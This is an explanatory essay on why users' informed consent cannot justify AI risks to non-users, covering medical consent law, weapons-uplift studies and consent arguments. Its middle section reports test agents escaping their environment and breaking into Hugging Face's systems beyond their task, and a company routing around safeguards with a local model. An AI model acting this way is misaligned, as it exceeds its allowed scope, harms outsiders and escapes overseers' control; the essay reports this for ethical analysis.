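# Why informed consent fails for AI risks that fall on non-users

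## Informed consent, non-users and the question of legitimacy

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary permission, given after disclosure and with understanding, for something that would otherwise wrong that person. A patient with a bad back gives it when a surgeon explains that spinal surgery carries a small chance of paralysis, and the patient weighs that chance against the pain and signs. A household that has never used a chatbot can also be endangered by someone else's use of one. If a stranger two towns away asks a chatbot how to get into the control system of the local water supplier, the safety of the household's tap water depends partly on the answer. The stranger clicked through the developer's terms of service, but nobody asked the household to agree to anything.

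Some AI models can help a user build a weapon or break into computers, and some can attack outsiders' systems themselves. The people harmed would often be non-users. Whether a developer or a user may expose them to such a risk is a question of legitimacy, meaning the standing to impose a risk on others. Medicine usually answers this question with informed consent, which works because the patient who accepts the risk is normally the one who bears it.

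A user is a person or organization that has accepted a developer's terms and operates the model, such as an accountant who pays for a chatbot and drafts letters with it. A non-user is a person exposed to a risk from someone else's use of a model or from the model's own actions, much as a pedestrian is exposed to a risk from other people's driving. The accountant is also a non-user with respect to any harm that arises outside her own use, such as when a thief uses the same chatbot to attack her bank. A third-party risk is one that a transaction between developer and user places on people outside the transaction. For example, a homeowner who hires a firm to fell a tall tree creates a third-party risk for the neighbor whose roof the tree could hit.

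### The elements of informed consent and where they came from

A yes counts as informed consent only with five things in place: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and authorization.

Disclosure means that whoever asks for permission says what will happen, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Courts have disagreed about how much to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a survey of the debate in bioethics, gives three legal standards: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. Understanding is a separate requirement, because most patients could not follow even a complete warning if it were written in medical Latin. On the common view, consent can still be valid when side effects are unknown purely because research is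 at an early stage. A volunteer can therefore agree to a drug trial before anybody knows what the drug does to the liver. By the same reasoning, a user can accept the unknown faults of a new model, provided the developer is not hiding the faults it knows about.

Voluntariness requires the absence of coercion (a threat of harm made to obtain compliance) and of undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Competence is the capacity to make the decision, which an infant or a comatose patient lacks. Authorization is the giving of consent, whether by signing a form or by holding out an arm for a needle. Philosophers dispute whether it needs any outward sign. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes one camp that thinks forming the right mental state is enough and another that thinks the person must also communicate it, or at least try to. Both views require the consenting person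 to do something, even if only mentally.

The legal history of informed consent usually starts with *Schloendorff v. Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered a charitable hospital in New York in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. She agreed to an examination under ether and, by her own account, told the doctors that there must be no operation. Surgeons removed a tumor while she was unconscious. Gangrene followed, and she lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault.

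That sentence is better known than the case it comes from. The doctors denied her story, and the court accepted it only because the trial judge had ruled against her without letting a jury decide. She lost the appeal as well, because the court held that the physicians were not the hospital's servants. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), an article on the hospital's archive, reports that earlier scholars had already questioned the use of the case as a byword for patient self-determination. According to the LSU Law Center, a doctor at that time needed only permission for what he was going to do and did not have to explain the risks.

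*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 required much more. It came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". That principle includes all five elements: legal capacity, a choice free of force and deceit, enough knowledge and understanding to decide, prior disclosure of the experiment's nature and purpose, and an affirmative decision.

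American law began to deal seriously with medical disclosure in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In February 1959, a Washington neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury without mentioning a risk of paralysis, which he later put at around one percent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about so slight a risk was bad medicine because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. It described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice" and held that what a doctor must disclose is set by law, which requires reasonable conduct in the circumstances, and is not limited by the custom of the profession. The court held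 that the decision belonged to the patient, even though Spence may well have been right that most patients should accept a one percent risk.

A few years later, a national commission created under a 1974 statute wrote the founding document of American research ethics, *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It makes investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood, a duty that grows with the seriousness of the risk. Its rules assume that the investigator can identify, inform and ask each subject. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research, and left the subject to a successor body. That exclusion matters for anyone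 who wants to apply the framework to the public release of a technology.

### Consent as a waiver

Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes permissive consent, the kind used in medical ethics, as releasing other people from duties. Renzo gives the example of a borrowed car. You have a right that I not take your car, so I have a duty not to take it. If you say I may have it for the weekend, you waive that right, my duty ends, and I do not wrong you by driving off.

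Renzo points out that even if you agree to let me take your car, taking it might still be wrong if my trip is trivial and your family will be stuck without transport for days. Your consent settles the matter between you and me, but it doesn't reduce your family's inconvenience. In Renzo's account, consent can change only duties owed to the person who consents, and not necessarily all of those.

Philosophers of law call this kind of ability a power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights defines a power as the ability, within a set of rules, to alter one's own or another's rights and duties. For example, a ship's captain can give a midshipman a duty to scrub the deck by ordering him to do it. People are unusually free in how they use the power to consent. According to *The Scope of Consent*, a person may use it for good reasons or bad ones, on a whim, or to impress the boss.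 This freedom is tolerable because the protection the person gives up is her own.

Only the holder of a claim, or someone entitled to act for the holder, can waive it by consent. Medicine relies on such stand-ins daily, when parents decide for children and proxies decide for unconscious patients. The HHS report recommends that the stand-in be someone likely to understand the incompetent person's situation and act in that person's interest, with a chance to observe the research as it proceeds and withdraw the subject. The timing of consent also matters. Canterbury was a minor under the law of the day, and his mother signed a consent form at the hospital only after the first operation was over. Witnesses disagreed about whether she had agreed by telephone beforehand.

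A lesser-known passage in the Schloendorff opinion comes close to the distinction between users and non-users. Courts of the period shielded charitable hospitals from suits over their physicians' negligence, partly on the theory that a patient who accepts charity waives the right to sue. The New York Court of Appeals noted that this waiver did not extend to "strangers", meaning people other than patients, so a hospital was liable if an employee wrongfully injured a stranger in the course of his work. The court also treated Schloendorff herself as a stranger to the operation. She had become a patient only for an examination, so whatever she had waived by entering the hospital did not cover the surgery. Similarly, the agreement made by the accountant with the chatbot subscription can cover one risk but not another. The analogy should not carry much legal weight, because the hospital's immunity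 was a peculiarity of charity law, but the reasoning about who had waived what does not depend on that immunity.

Once it is clear who bears the risk, we should first check whether anyone's consent covers the household whose water supply is endangered.

### Benefit, disclosure and standing

People who argue about dangerous technologies often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a risk is worth taking, whether those affected were told about it, and whether anyone had the standing to impose it.

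If a competent adult who is a Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving blood transfusion, her doctors may not give it, even though they have explained everything and the transfusion is plainly worth its risks on medical grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by calling informed consent a legitimacy requirement, meaning that a substantial intervention is impermissible without it, even if the intervention would help the patient, her physicians recommend it and other people would benefit. According to the entry, the rule holds only in the absence of severe jeopardy to third parties. So even where consent is at its strongest, danger to outsiders can limit the effect of a patient's refusal.

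A consenting adult can also have every right to take a risk that is a bad bargain. Mountaineers do so every season.

The HHS report treats consent and the weighing of risks and benefits as separate questions. It derives the consent requirement from respect for persons, and the weighing from beneficence, the duty to do good and avoid harm. Reviewers weighing the risks and benefits should consider effects on the subject's family and on society, but permission comes only from the subject or the subject's representative. This arrangement does little damage in most medical research, where the serious physical risk falls on the volunteer, but it helps much less with a product whose worst risks fall on people who never volunteered.

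Disclosing a risk honestly does not establish a right to impose it. Suppose a company tells every resident of a street, accurately and in plain words, that it will store explosives in one of the houses. Some residents may even decide that the cheap fuel or the jobs make it worthwhile, but the company has still not shown that it was entitled to put the explosives there. A developer that publishes a frank account of a model's hazards is in a similar position toward non-users.

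Imposing a risk without individual consent is not always illegitimate, though. Changes to traffic rules greatly affect the number of road deaths, yet hardly anyone believes that each citizen must agree to them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from research, the study of anonymized health records. The main danger is a data breach, which few patients could assess reliably, and the entry suggests that legal and technical safeguards, with a democratic decision on any remaining risk, would protect them better than a consent form. Standing can therefore come from something other than the consent of each person exposed. One candidate is democratic authorization, which is permission given, for example by statute or referendum, through a decision procedure that answers to the people exposed.

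### Terms for the model and for the law

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the model acts without authorization. The same ability can also be useful, just as a locksmith's skill can help a family locked out of its home as well as a burglar.

Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other available tools. Suppose a would-be burglar can open a certain lock one time in ten with a library manual, and four times in ten with a locksmith coaching him by telephone. The coaching gives him an uplift of thirty percentage points. If he could already open the lock four times in ten with the manual alone, the uplift would be zero, however expert the coaching sounded. A claim about uplift therefore means little unless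 we know what the person could have done without the model.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused to another, and it has two main forms. Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent toward the customer who slips on it, but one who mops it up within a minute probably is not. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone took reasonable care. In many places, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor must pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had taken every sensible precaution. This difference can decide an injured non-user's case, because a developer that tested its model with reasonable care may owe nothing under negligence.

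### The order of the assessment

Someone assessing a particular release first identifies whom the model could harm, how, and whether those people are users or non-users with respect to that harm. Once it is clear whose permission matters, the assessor checks whether the members of each group, or anyone entitled to act for them, agreed to the risk.

If nobody consented, the assessor asks what else could justify imposing the risk. The assessor then considers democratic authorization, including what it would require, what existing AI law permits, and what information lawmakers or regulators had when they permitted it. The last step is to assess liability by asking whether an injured non-user could win damages in court and whether the defendant could pay them. A driver with no insurance and no savings is judgment-proof, which means the driver cannot pay the damages a court might award and so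 is not fully deterred by them. The same could be true of a wealthy company if the disaster were large enough.

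## Identifying who bears each risk

An assessor can work out who bears a risk by starting from the injury and tracing it back to the model. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to rewire his kitchen and gets a wrong answer. If he gets an electric shock, he at least chose to ask. If the wiring starts a fire that spreads upstairs, the woman who lives there is harmed by advice she never requested. The chatbot made the same mistake both times, so an assessor can't tell whose permission matters from a list of the model's faults. For each possible injury, the assessor has to ask who acted, who got hurt, and whether the injured person could have declined the risk.

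Consent requires a realistic option to decline. The man could have called an electrician, but the woman upstairs could have avoided the fire only by living somewhere else. It would be odd to say that she accepted the risk of a chatbot's errors by staying in her flat.

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by, for example, running programs or logging in to websites. It can cause harm by doing something nobody asked it to do, and the person harmed may have no connection with the developer or any of the product's users.

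The evidence on these risks is uneven. For weapons, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and Anthropic published its own tests in the June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Unauthorized action has had a real victim, the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models were responsible. For cyberattacks by users, an assessor has to rely more on expert judgment, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected from 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

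| Risk | Who acts | Who is harmed | Could the harmed person have declined? | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to a user | The user, following the model's answer | Usually the user, sometimes people nearby | The user could; people nearby could not | Hong and colleagues found that models often gave novices wrong laboratory materials |
| Weapons uplift | A user trying to build a weapon | Anyone within the weapon's reach | No | Hong and colleagues: no significant difference among novices with 2025 models. Anthropic: probable help to expert teams with a 2026 model, untested in a laboratory |
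| Cyberattack by a user | A user attacking a computer system | The system's owner and the people who depend on it | No | Indirect: the Hugging Face breach shows the ability without a malicious user; Saeri and colleagues give expert estimates |
| Unauthorized action by an agent | The model, going beyond its task | Outsiders whose systems it enters, sometimes its operator | The operator could; outsiders could not | The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI attributed to its own models |
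| Violence by a user | A user who attacks someone after talking with a model | The victim | No | Claims made in lawsuits |

The owner of a computer system can patch it and watch for intruders. These precautions lower the chance of harm, but they don't let the owner decline the risk, and taking them doesn't imply consent to it.

### Weapons uplift among novices and experts

Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help beginners do difficult laboratory biology, rather than answer questions about it. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups: 77 were allowed to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that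 developers use to block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

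The chatbots may still have helped. In growing cells, the most manageable of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, and was statistically significant. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that a chatbot multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the chatbot reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

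So few people finished that the main comparison had little statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is therefore weak grounds for telling the public that chatbots did not double those odds.

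The chatbots also gave bad advice, frequently producing wrong genetic sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single chatbot. The participants bore the risk of this bad advice, which wasted their time, but they could have stopped using the chatbots. All 153 had also given written consent to take part after safety training, whereas people within reach of a real weapon would have no chance to consent.

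Anthropic tested a newer model with more skilled people. The public version of that model, Fable 5, has safeguards against weapons work, but most of the human exercises used an early version of Mythos 5 with the safeguards removed. Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It found this hard to answer with full confidence and decided to treat the model as though it could. It also asked whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a team and materially improve its chances of success.

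Much of the evidence came from small exercises. In one, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that this kind of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another exercise, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled chatbot user, planned a biological catastrophe on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

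The trial and the system card disagree less than they seem to, because they involved different people and models and measured different things. Hong and colleagues counted physical results from beginners using models that were a year older, while Anthropic had experts judge plans by trained scientists. A beginner who can't keep cells alive may gain little from a model that saves an expert two months of reading, and an expert's excellent plan may still fail in the lab. Anthropic also separates the two groups when writing about Sonnet 5, a less capable model. It considers the uplift limited for people who lack the ability to make weapons, and is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have it.

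The trial is better designed, with a control group and an outcome measure chosen in advance, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The system card is closer to current models, but its tests are weaker and were run largely by the company that sells those models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment on a later version, urges the company to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, and with experienced scientists as well as beginners, would resolve far more of the uncertainty than another round of graded plans.

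Uplift affects the size of the risk but not who bears it, and nearly all the people who bear it are non-users. Even the attacker may not be a user in the strict sense of someone who has accepted the terms of service. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

### Outsiders harmed by agents in 2026

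In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No OpenAI customer had asked for an attack. OpenAI's own staff had given the agents problems from a test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents had left the test environment.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys that services use to identify themselves. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the stolen keys and bring in outside investigators. When it published the notice on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruders had touched customer or partner data. It advised its users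 to replace their access keys as a precaution.

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own detection systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack's peak to July 11–13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence that its agents were the attackers only on July 20, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A developer can't warn outsiders about an attack it hasn't noticed, and Hugging Face knew about this one before OpenAI did.

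Other outsiders were less directly involved. OpenAI reported on July 28 that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It had seen no wider damage to those services and said it would keep notifying their owners. It did not say whether anyone would notify the account holders, who are a separate group from the owners.

OpenAI's models also reached outsiders on occasions other than the Hugging Face breach. The company found a few accounts that the models had used during other tests, though nothing as severe or as large as the breach.

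These cases are the best evidence that the risk to outsiders is real, but they are unusual. All of them arose in OpenAI's own tests, with protections reduced in the Hugging Face case, so we can't infer from them how often a model sold to the public would do the same for an ordinary customer. They are still relevant to cyberattacks by users, because OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in tests also work against real systems, and a criminal who got past the safeguards could use those abilities. The known victims may not be typical either. Hugging Face has security staff, who caught the intruders within days. A dental practice might never have found out, and the attack would then have gone uncounted.

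### Expert views on exposure and responsibility

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to it, and how responsible each was for dealing with it. The actors included members of the public and the firms that supply computing power.

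On a five-point scale, users and "affected stakeholders" (those whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly) received median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers mostly scored 3 or 4. For responsibility, developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most risks. Affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3. One participant wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

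The experts also put the chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21 percent on average, or 12 percent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as a summary of what experts believe, and note that specialists often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than those who don't.

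The ratings of who is exposed are more useful here, but the assessor still has to separate people harmed through their own use of AI from people harmed in other ways. An expert who scored users as highly vulnerable to cyberattacks might have been thinking of someone whose own agent leaks his passwords, or of someone whose bank is attacked by a stranger. The study counts both as users, though only the first is harmed through his own use. The study also measured exposure partly by how much an actor interacts with or depends on AI. This measure suits a hospital that uses a lot of AI software better than a household that has none but could still be harmed through its water supply.

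Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual and disagreement about who is responsible as largely about values. The experts' broad agreement that developers are responsible for preventing harm is therefore a well-informed moral judgment. It doesn't give developers permission to create the risk. For example, we hold a blasting company responsible for the neighborhood's safety whether or not it had a right to blast there.

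### People who fit more than one description

Hugging Face was a non-user when the agents broke in, but it became a user a few days later, when its staff turned to commercial models from outside providers to reconstruct the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from a criminal preparing one, so the staff switched to a freely available model on their own machines. Any time they lost to the safeguards was a drawback of products they had chosen to use. But even if one of those providers was OpenAI, accepting its terms to analyze a log would not have meant consenting to the break-in.

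Hugging Face was in the same position as the accountant whose bank is attacked. If we classify people separately for each harm, a developer can't reduce the number of non-users by signing up more customers. Even if every adult in a town subscribed to the same chatbot, they would all still be non-users with respect to a stranger's attack on the town's water supply.

Identifying who bears a risk takes more care when a company uses a model on behalf of its customers. Suppose a clinic lets an agent manage its appointments, and the agent deletes a week of bookings. The clinic bears the lost income as a user, because it accepted the developer's terms and operates the model. A patient who misses a cancer treatment is a non-user, because the harm reached her through the clinic's use of the model. The assessment therefore records the deletion as two risks, one borne by the clinic and the other by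 the patient.

Suppose instead that the patient types a question about her medicine into a chatbot on the clinic's website and gets a dangerous answer. Saeri and colleagues would probably class her as a user, because their definition covers anyone who uses or relies on an AI system without significantly modifying it, and they would call the clinic a "deployer". But she never accepted the developer's terms and may not know which developer made the model, so she is a non-user for the purpose of deciding whose permission matters.

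Unlike the household with the water supply, she can refuse if the clinic tells her that a model is answering and offers a nurse on the telephone instead. The assessor should record that she has this choice. A patient whose scan the clinic runs through a model is also a non-user, but he has no chance to refuse unless somebody tells him.

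## Checking whether anyone's consent covers the risk

After listing the risks and who bears them, the assessor checks whether the people who bear each risk have consented to it. Users have often consented to the risks they face from their own use. For example, an accountant who knows that chatbots invent figures but still drafts her letters with one has accepted the risk of an embarrassing letter.

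Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, studied whether consent could work for nanomaterials, substances engineered at a tiny scale whose toxicity is often uncertain. In their model, one party may impose a risk on another only if the other has agreed to it. A shopper who buys a nanomaterial product might count as consenting under this model. But they limit their analysis to shoppers and workers because they accept that informed consent does not suit risks that people are exposed to collectively.

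When a model endangers non-users, the person who says yes is no longer the person who bears the risk. The argument that user consent cannot cover such a risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent gives up only the claims of the person who consents, or of someone that person is entitled to act for.
2. The people exposed to weapons uplift, cyberattacks and runaway agents hold claims of their own against being harmed in these ways.
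3. Users have no authority to give up those people's claims.
4. Therefore the users' consent leaves those claims standing.

The borrowed car illustrates the first premise, since the owner's permission did nothing for the family left without transport. The third premise is true of nearly every user, with some exceptions. A parent can agree to a small risk for a child. A hospital's chief executive can accept the risk that an agent will delete the hospital's own files, but she can't give up a patient's claim to safe treatment. A government ministry that buys a subscription is a harder case, because governments have some authority to permit risks to their citizens. But that authority comes from public law, and the ministry does not exercise it by ticking a box as a customer.

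The second premise is the easiest to attack. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026), a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, points out that we constantly impose small risks on people without asking them. When he drives to work, he exposes every pedestrian he passes to a tiny chance of death, and none of them has a right to be asked first. He also imagines a case in which driving slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying home slightly raises the chance that his floor collapses onto the neighbor below. He has to do one or the other, but if the pedestrian and the neighbor each had a veto, he might be forbidden to do either.

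Steel is right that nobody has a general right to refuse every risk, but a user's consent still doesn't change whether a developer may put non-users at risk. If the danger to a household's water supply is so slight that the household has no claim against it, the developer doesn't need anyone's permission. If the danger is serious enough to give the household a claim, the user can't waive that claim.

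### Terms of use and fuller warnings

A developer's terms of use are an agreement between the developer and the user. If a developer added a clause in which the user accepted all risks "on behalf of the community", the clause would fail because the user can't consent for the community, just as I can't sell you my neighbor's bicycle. If the terms instead required a business customer to cover the developer's costs when an outsider sued, that clause would settle which of the two companies pays. The developer would need it only because the outsider might still have a claim.

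Warning users better would not give them authority over other people's safety. Suppose a company replaced its terms with a one-page summary of everything it knew about weapons uplift and hacking, and tested every customer on it before opening an account. The users' consent would be much better informed, but it would still cover only the risks they bear themselves. Similarly, a passenger who knows that a car has bad brakes can accept the risk of riding in it, but that knowledge doesn't entitle the passenger to accept the risk for a cyclist in the next lane.

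A user who has read a warning that a model can damage outside systems, and still leaves it running unattended, is more to blame than one who had no idea. But publishing the warning would not give outsiders a way to refuse the risk. Spruit and colleagues think that valid consent depends on having room to reflect, but they note that reflection can't make up for a lack of alternatives.

### Widespread use as public consent

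A defender of the developers might argue that the public has, in effect, accepted chatbots because so many people now use them. Wong describes a general version of this argument in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a philosophical study of proposals to alter the climate deliberately. On that view, people's purchases show which risks they accept, so the market provides a baseline of implied consent. A related approach treats a new technology as accepted if its level of risk is similar to that of a technology people already accept.

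Wong thinks both inferences rest on shaky assumptions. They require an objective measure for comparing the risks of different technologies. They also assume that people apply the same values when shopping as in public life, and that those values don't change over time. Anyone who claimed to know all this could then declare what everyone else had consented to. The comparison is even weaker when the probabilities are unknown, as they are for geoengineering. The same problem applies to weapons uplift, which remained very uncertain after the laboratory trial with novices.

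A simpler problem with reading consent into mass use is that people can't avoid the risk by refusing to use the product. Someone who buys a ski pass accepts some risk of an avalanche, because she could have avoided it by staying at home. But if a woman refuses to open a chatbot account because she fears an attack on the town's water supply, the water remains just as vulnerable. If she later opens an account to help her son with his homework, that shows only that she finds the product useful. We can't infer that she accepts the risk to the water, because she had no way to decline it.

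The argument would be stronger if the terms said plainly that each user accepts the danger from other people's misuse. A user who understood this might waive her own claim. But some users would be employees, and Spruit and colleagues note that a worker's relationship with an employer affects how voluntary the worker's exposure is. Even a valid waiver would cover only the people who signed, so a neighbor who has never used a chatbot would keep every claim he had.

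### Asking everyone exposed

Asking non-users directly for their consent works well when they are few and easy to find. For example, a company can agree to a staged attack on its own computers, choose the date, and stop the attack if something goes wrong. Businesses regularly hire security firms to run such attacks.

In 2006, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent does not fit decisions that affect people as a group, as many engineering projects do. One of his reasons was that nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI could not have asked Hugging Face to accept an attack that OpenAI never planned, or listed the four accounts on other services that its agents would use. The risk of a weapon is even harder to assign to named people, because the victims depend on where a future attacker strikes.

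Hansson gave the most weight to a different objection, that under informed consent people are asked to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be able to help develop the alternatives. A resident might accept the release of a new chatbot if it refused all questions about industrial control systems, but she can't say so if the developer only asks her whether to release the model as it stands.

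Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains the objection that matters most for AI, which is that giving every affected person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people. Anything less would, in Hansson's words, leave "individuals without the right to opt out", and he thought it wrong to call that informed consent.

We can calculate how demanding the veto is. Suppose each person refuses independently with probability *p*. In a group of *N* people, the expected number of refusals is *pN*, and the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. Let *p* be one in a million, which would be astonishing agreement on any political question.

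| Group | Chance that each person refuses | Expected refusals | Chance that everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | About 37% |
| City of 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| World of 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About e^(−8000) |
| Street of 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | About 37% |

In decimal form, e^(−8000) has more than 3,400 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. For the world to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each person would have to refuse only about once in 11.5 billion requests. Even if only one person in a hundred refuses, a group of 69 people has just an even chance of unanimity.

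Real people don't decide independently. Neighbors talk, and a popular politician or a frightening news story could change millions of answers at once. The chance of unanimity could therefore be much higher than in the table, or lower. But the expected number of refusals doesn't depend on whether people decide independently. Under a veto one refusal is enough, and we should expect 8,000 worldwide as long as the average chance of refusing is one in a million.

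The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that all 8 billion people can answer. Many are small children, for whom someone else would have to decide. Even unanimous consent might not last. Medical volunteers can withdraw at any time, and Steel points out that a consistent rule would give bystanders the same right, even if the research had to stop.

A developer who wants to expose the whole public to a risk can't assume consent just because getting it from everyone is impossible. If a surgeon can't reach an unconscious patient's family, she may have good reasons to operate, but the family's silence isn't one of them. The developer likewise needs some justification other than consent.

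### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research has the most developed rules on consent, but they protect volunteers far better than the people around them. Resnik (2008), in *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, found that most regulations and guidelines did not address risks to third parties, and that the US federal rules mentioned only a duty to minimize risks to research subjects. Trying out a safety measure in a home, for example, could endanger other people who live there, and a study of farm workers could create risks for the farmer who employs them. Some writers took this omission to mean that ethics committees perhaps should not consider such risks. Others argued that researchers' duty to avoid causing harm covers third parties wherever a risk to them can be identified and prevented.

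Steel reports that in 2026, US standards still set no specific limits on the risks researchers may impose on nonparticipants, and did not require nonparticipants' consent. He credits the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch with pointing out that this is hard to reconcile with the fact that participants and bystanders seem morally equal.

The clearest cases are human infection studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines or learn about a disease. A volunteer who consents to the risk of fever may then infect someone on the bus who has not consented. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) draws on a literature review and interviews with 45 scientists and ethicists, and describes several ways to deal with the risk to outsiders.

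Researchers can keep the volunteers in a secure unit until they are no longer contagious, or study a mosquito-borne disease in a city without the mosquitoes that carry it. An expert report on proposed Zika virus trials took the strictest position on protecting bystanders. According to Steel, the report argued that bystanders generally can't learn about such a risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it, so the risk is reasonable only if researchers can bring it close to zero.

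Isolation may keep volunteers away from their families for weeks. It also conflicts with their right to leave a study at any time, since a volunteer who leaves while infectious increases the risk to people outside the study. Jamrozik and Selgelid regard this conflict as unresolved. A developer testing a model has an easier task in one respect, because there is no volunteer with a right to leave, but OpenAI's agents still got out of their test environment.

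If some risk remains, researchers can monitor the surrounding area for infections and compare the genes of any germs they find with those of the strain used in the trial. A match would show that the trial may have caused the case. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents as the attackers. Better tracing would help victims of AI attacks find out who harmed them, but tracing can begin only after something has gone wrong.

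These measures make the risk smaller or the harm easier to detect, but none of them creates consent. They might still be enough when the remaining danger is trivial, though even in medicine people disagree about how small the risk must be. Some of the experts whom Jamrozik and Selgelid interviewed thought that a single extra infection hardly mattered in a place where the disease was already common, while other people may regard every infection caused by researchers as serious. A developer could similarly argue that one more attack makes little difference on an internet full of hackers, but a dental practice that lost its patients' records in that attack would probably disagree.

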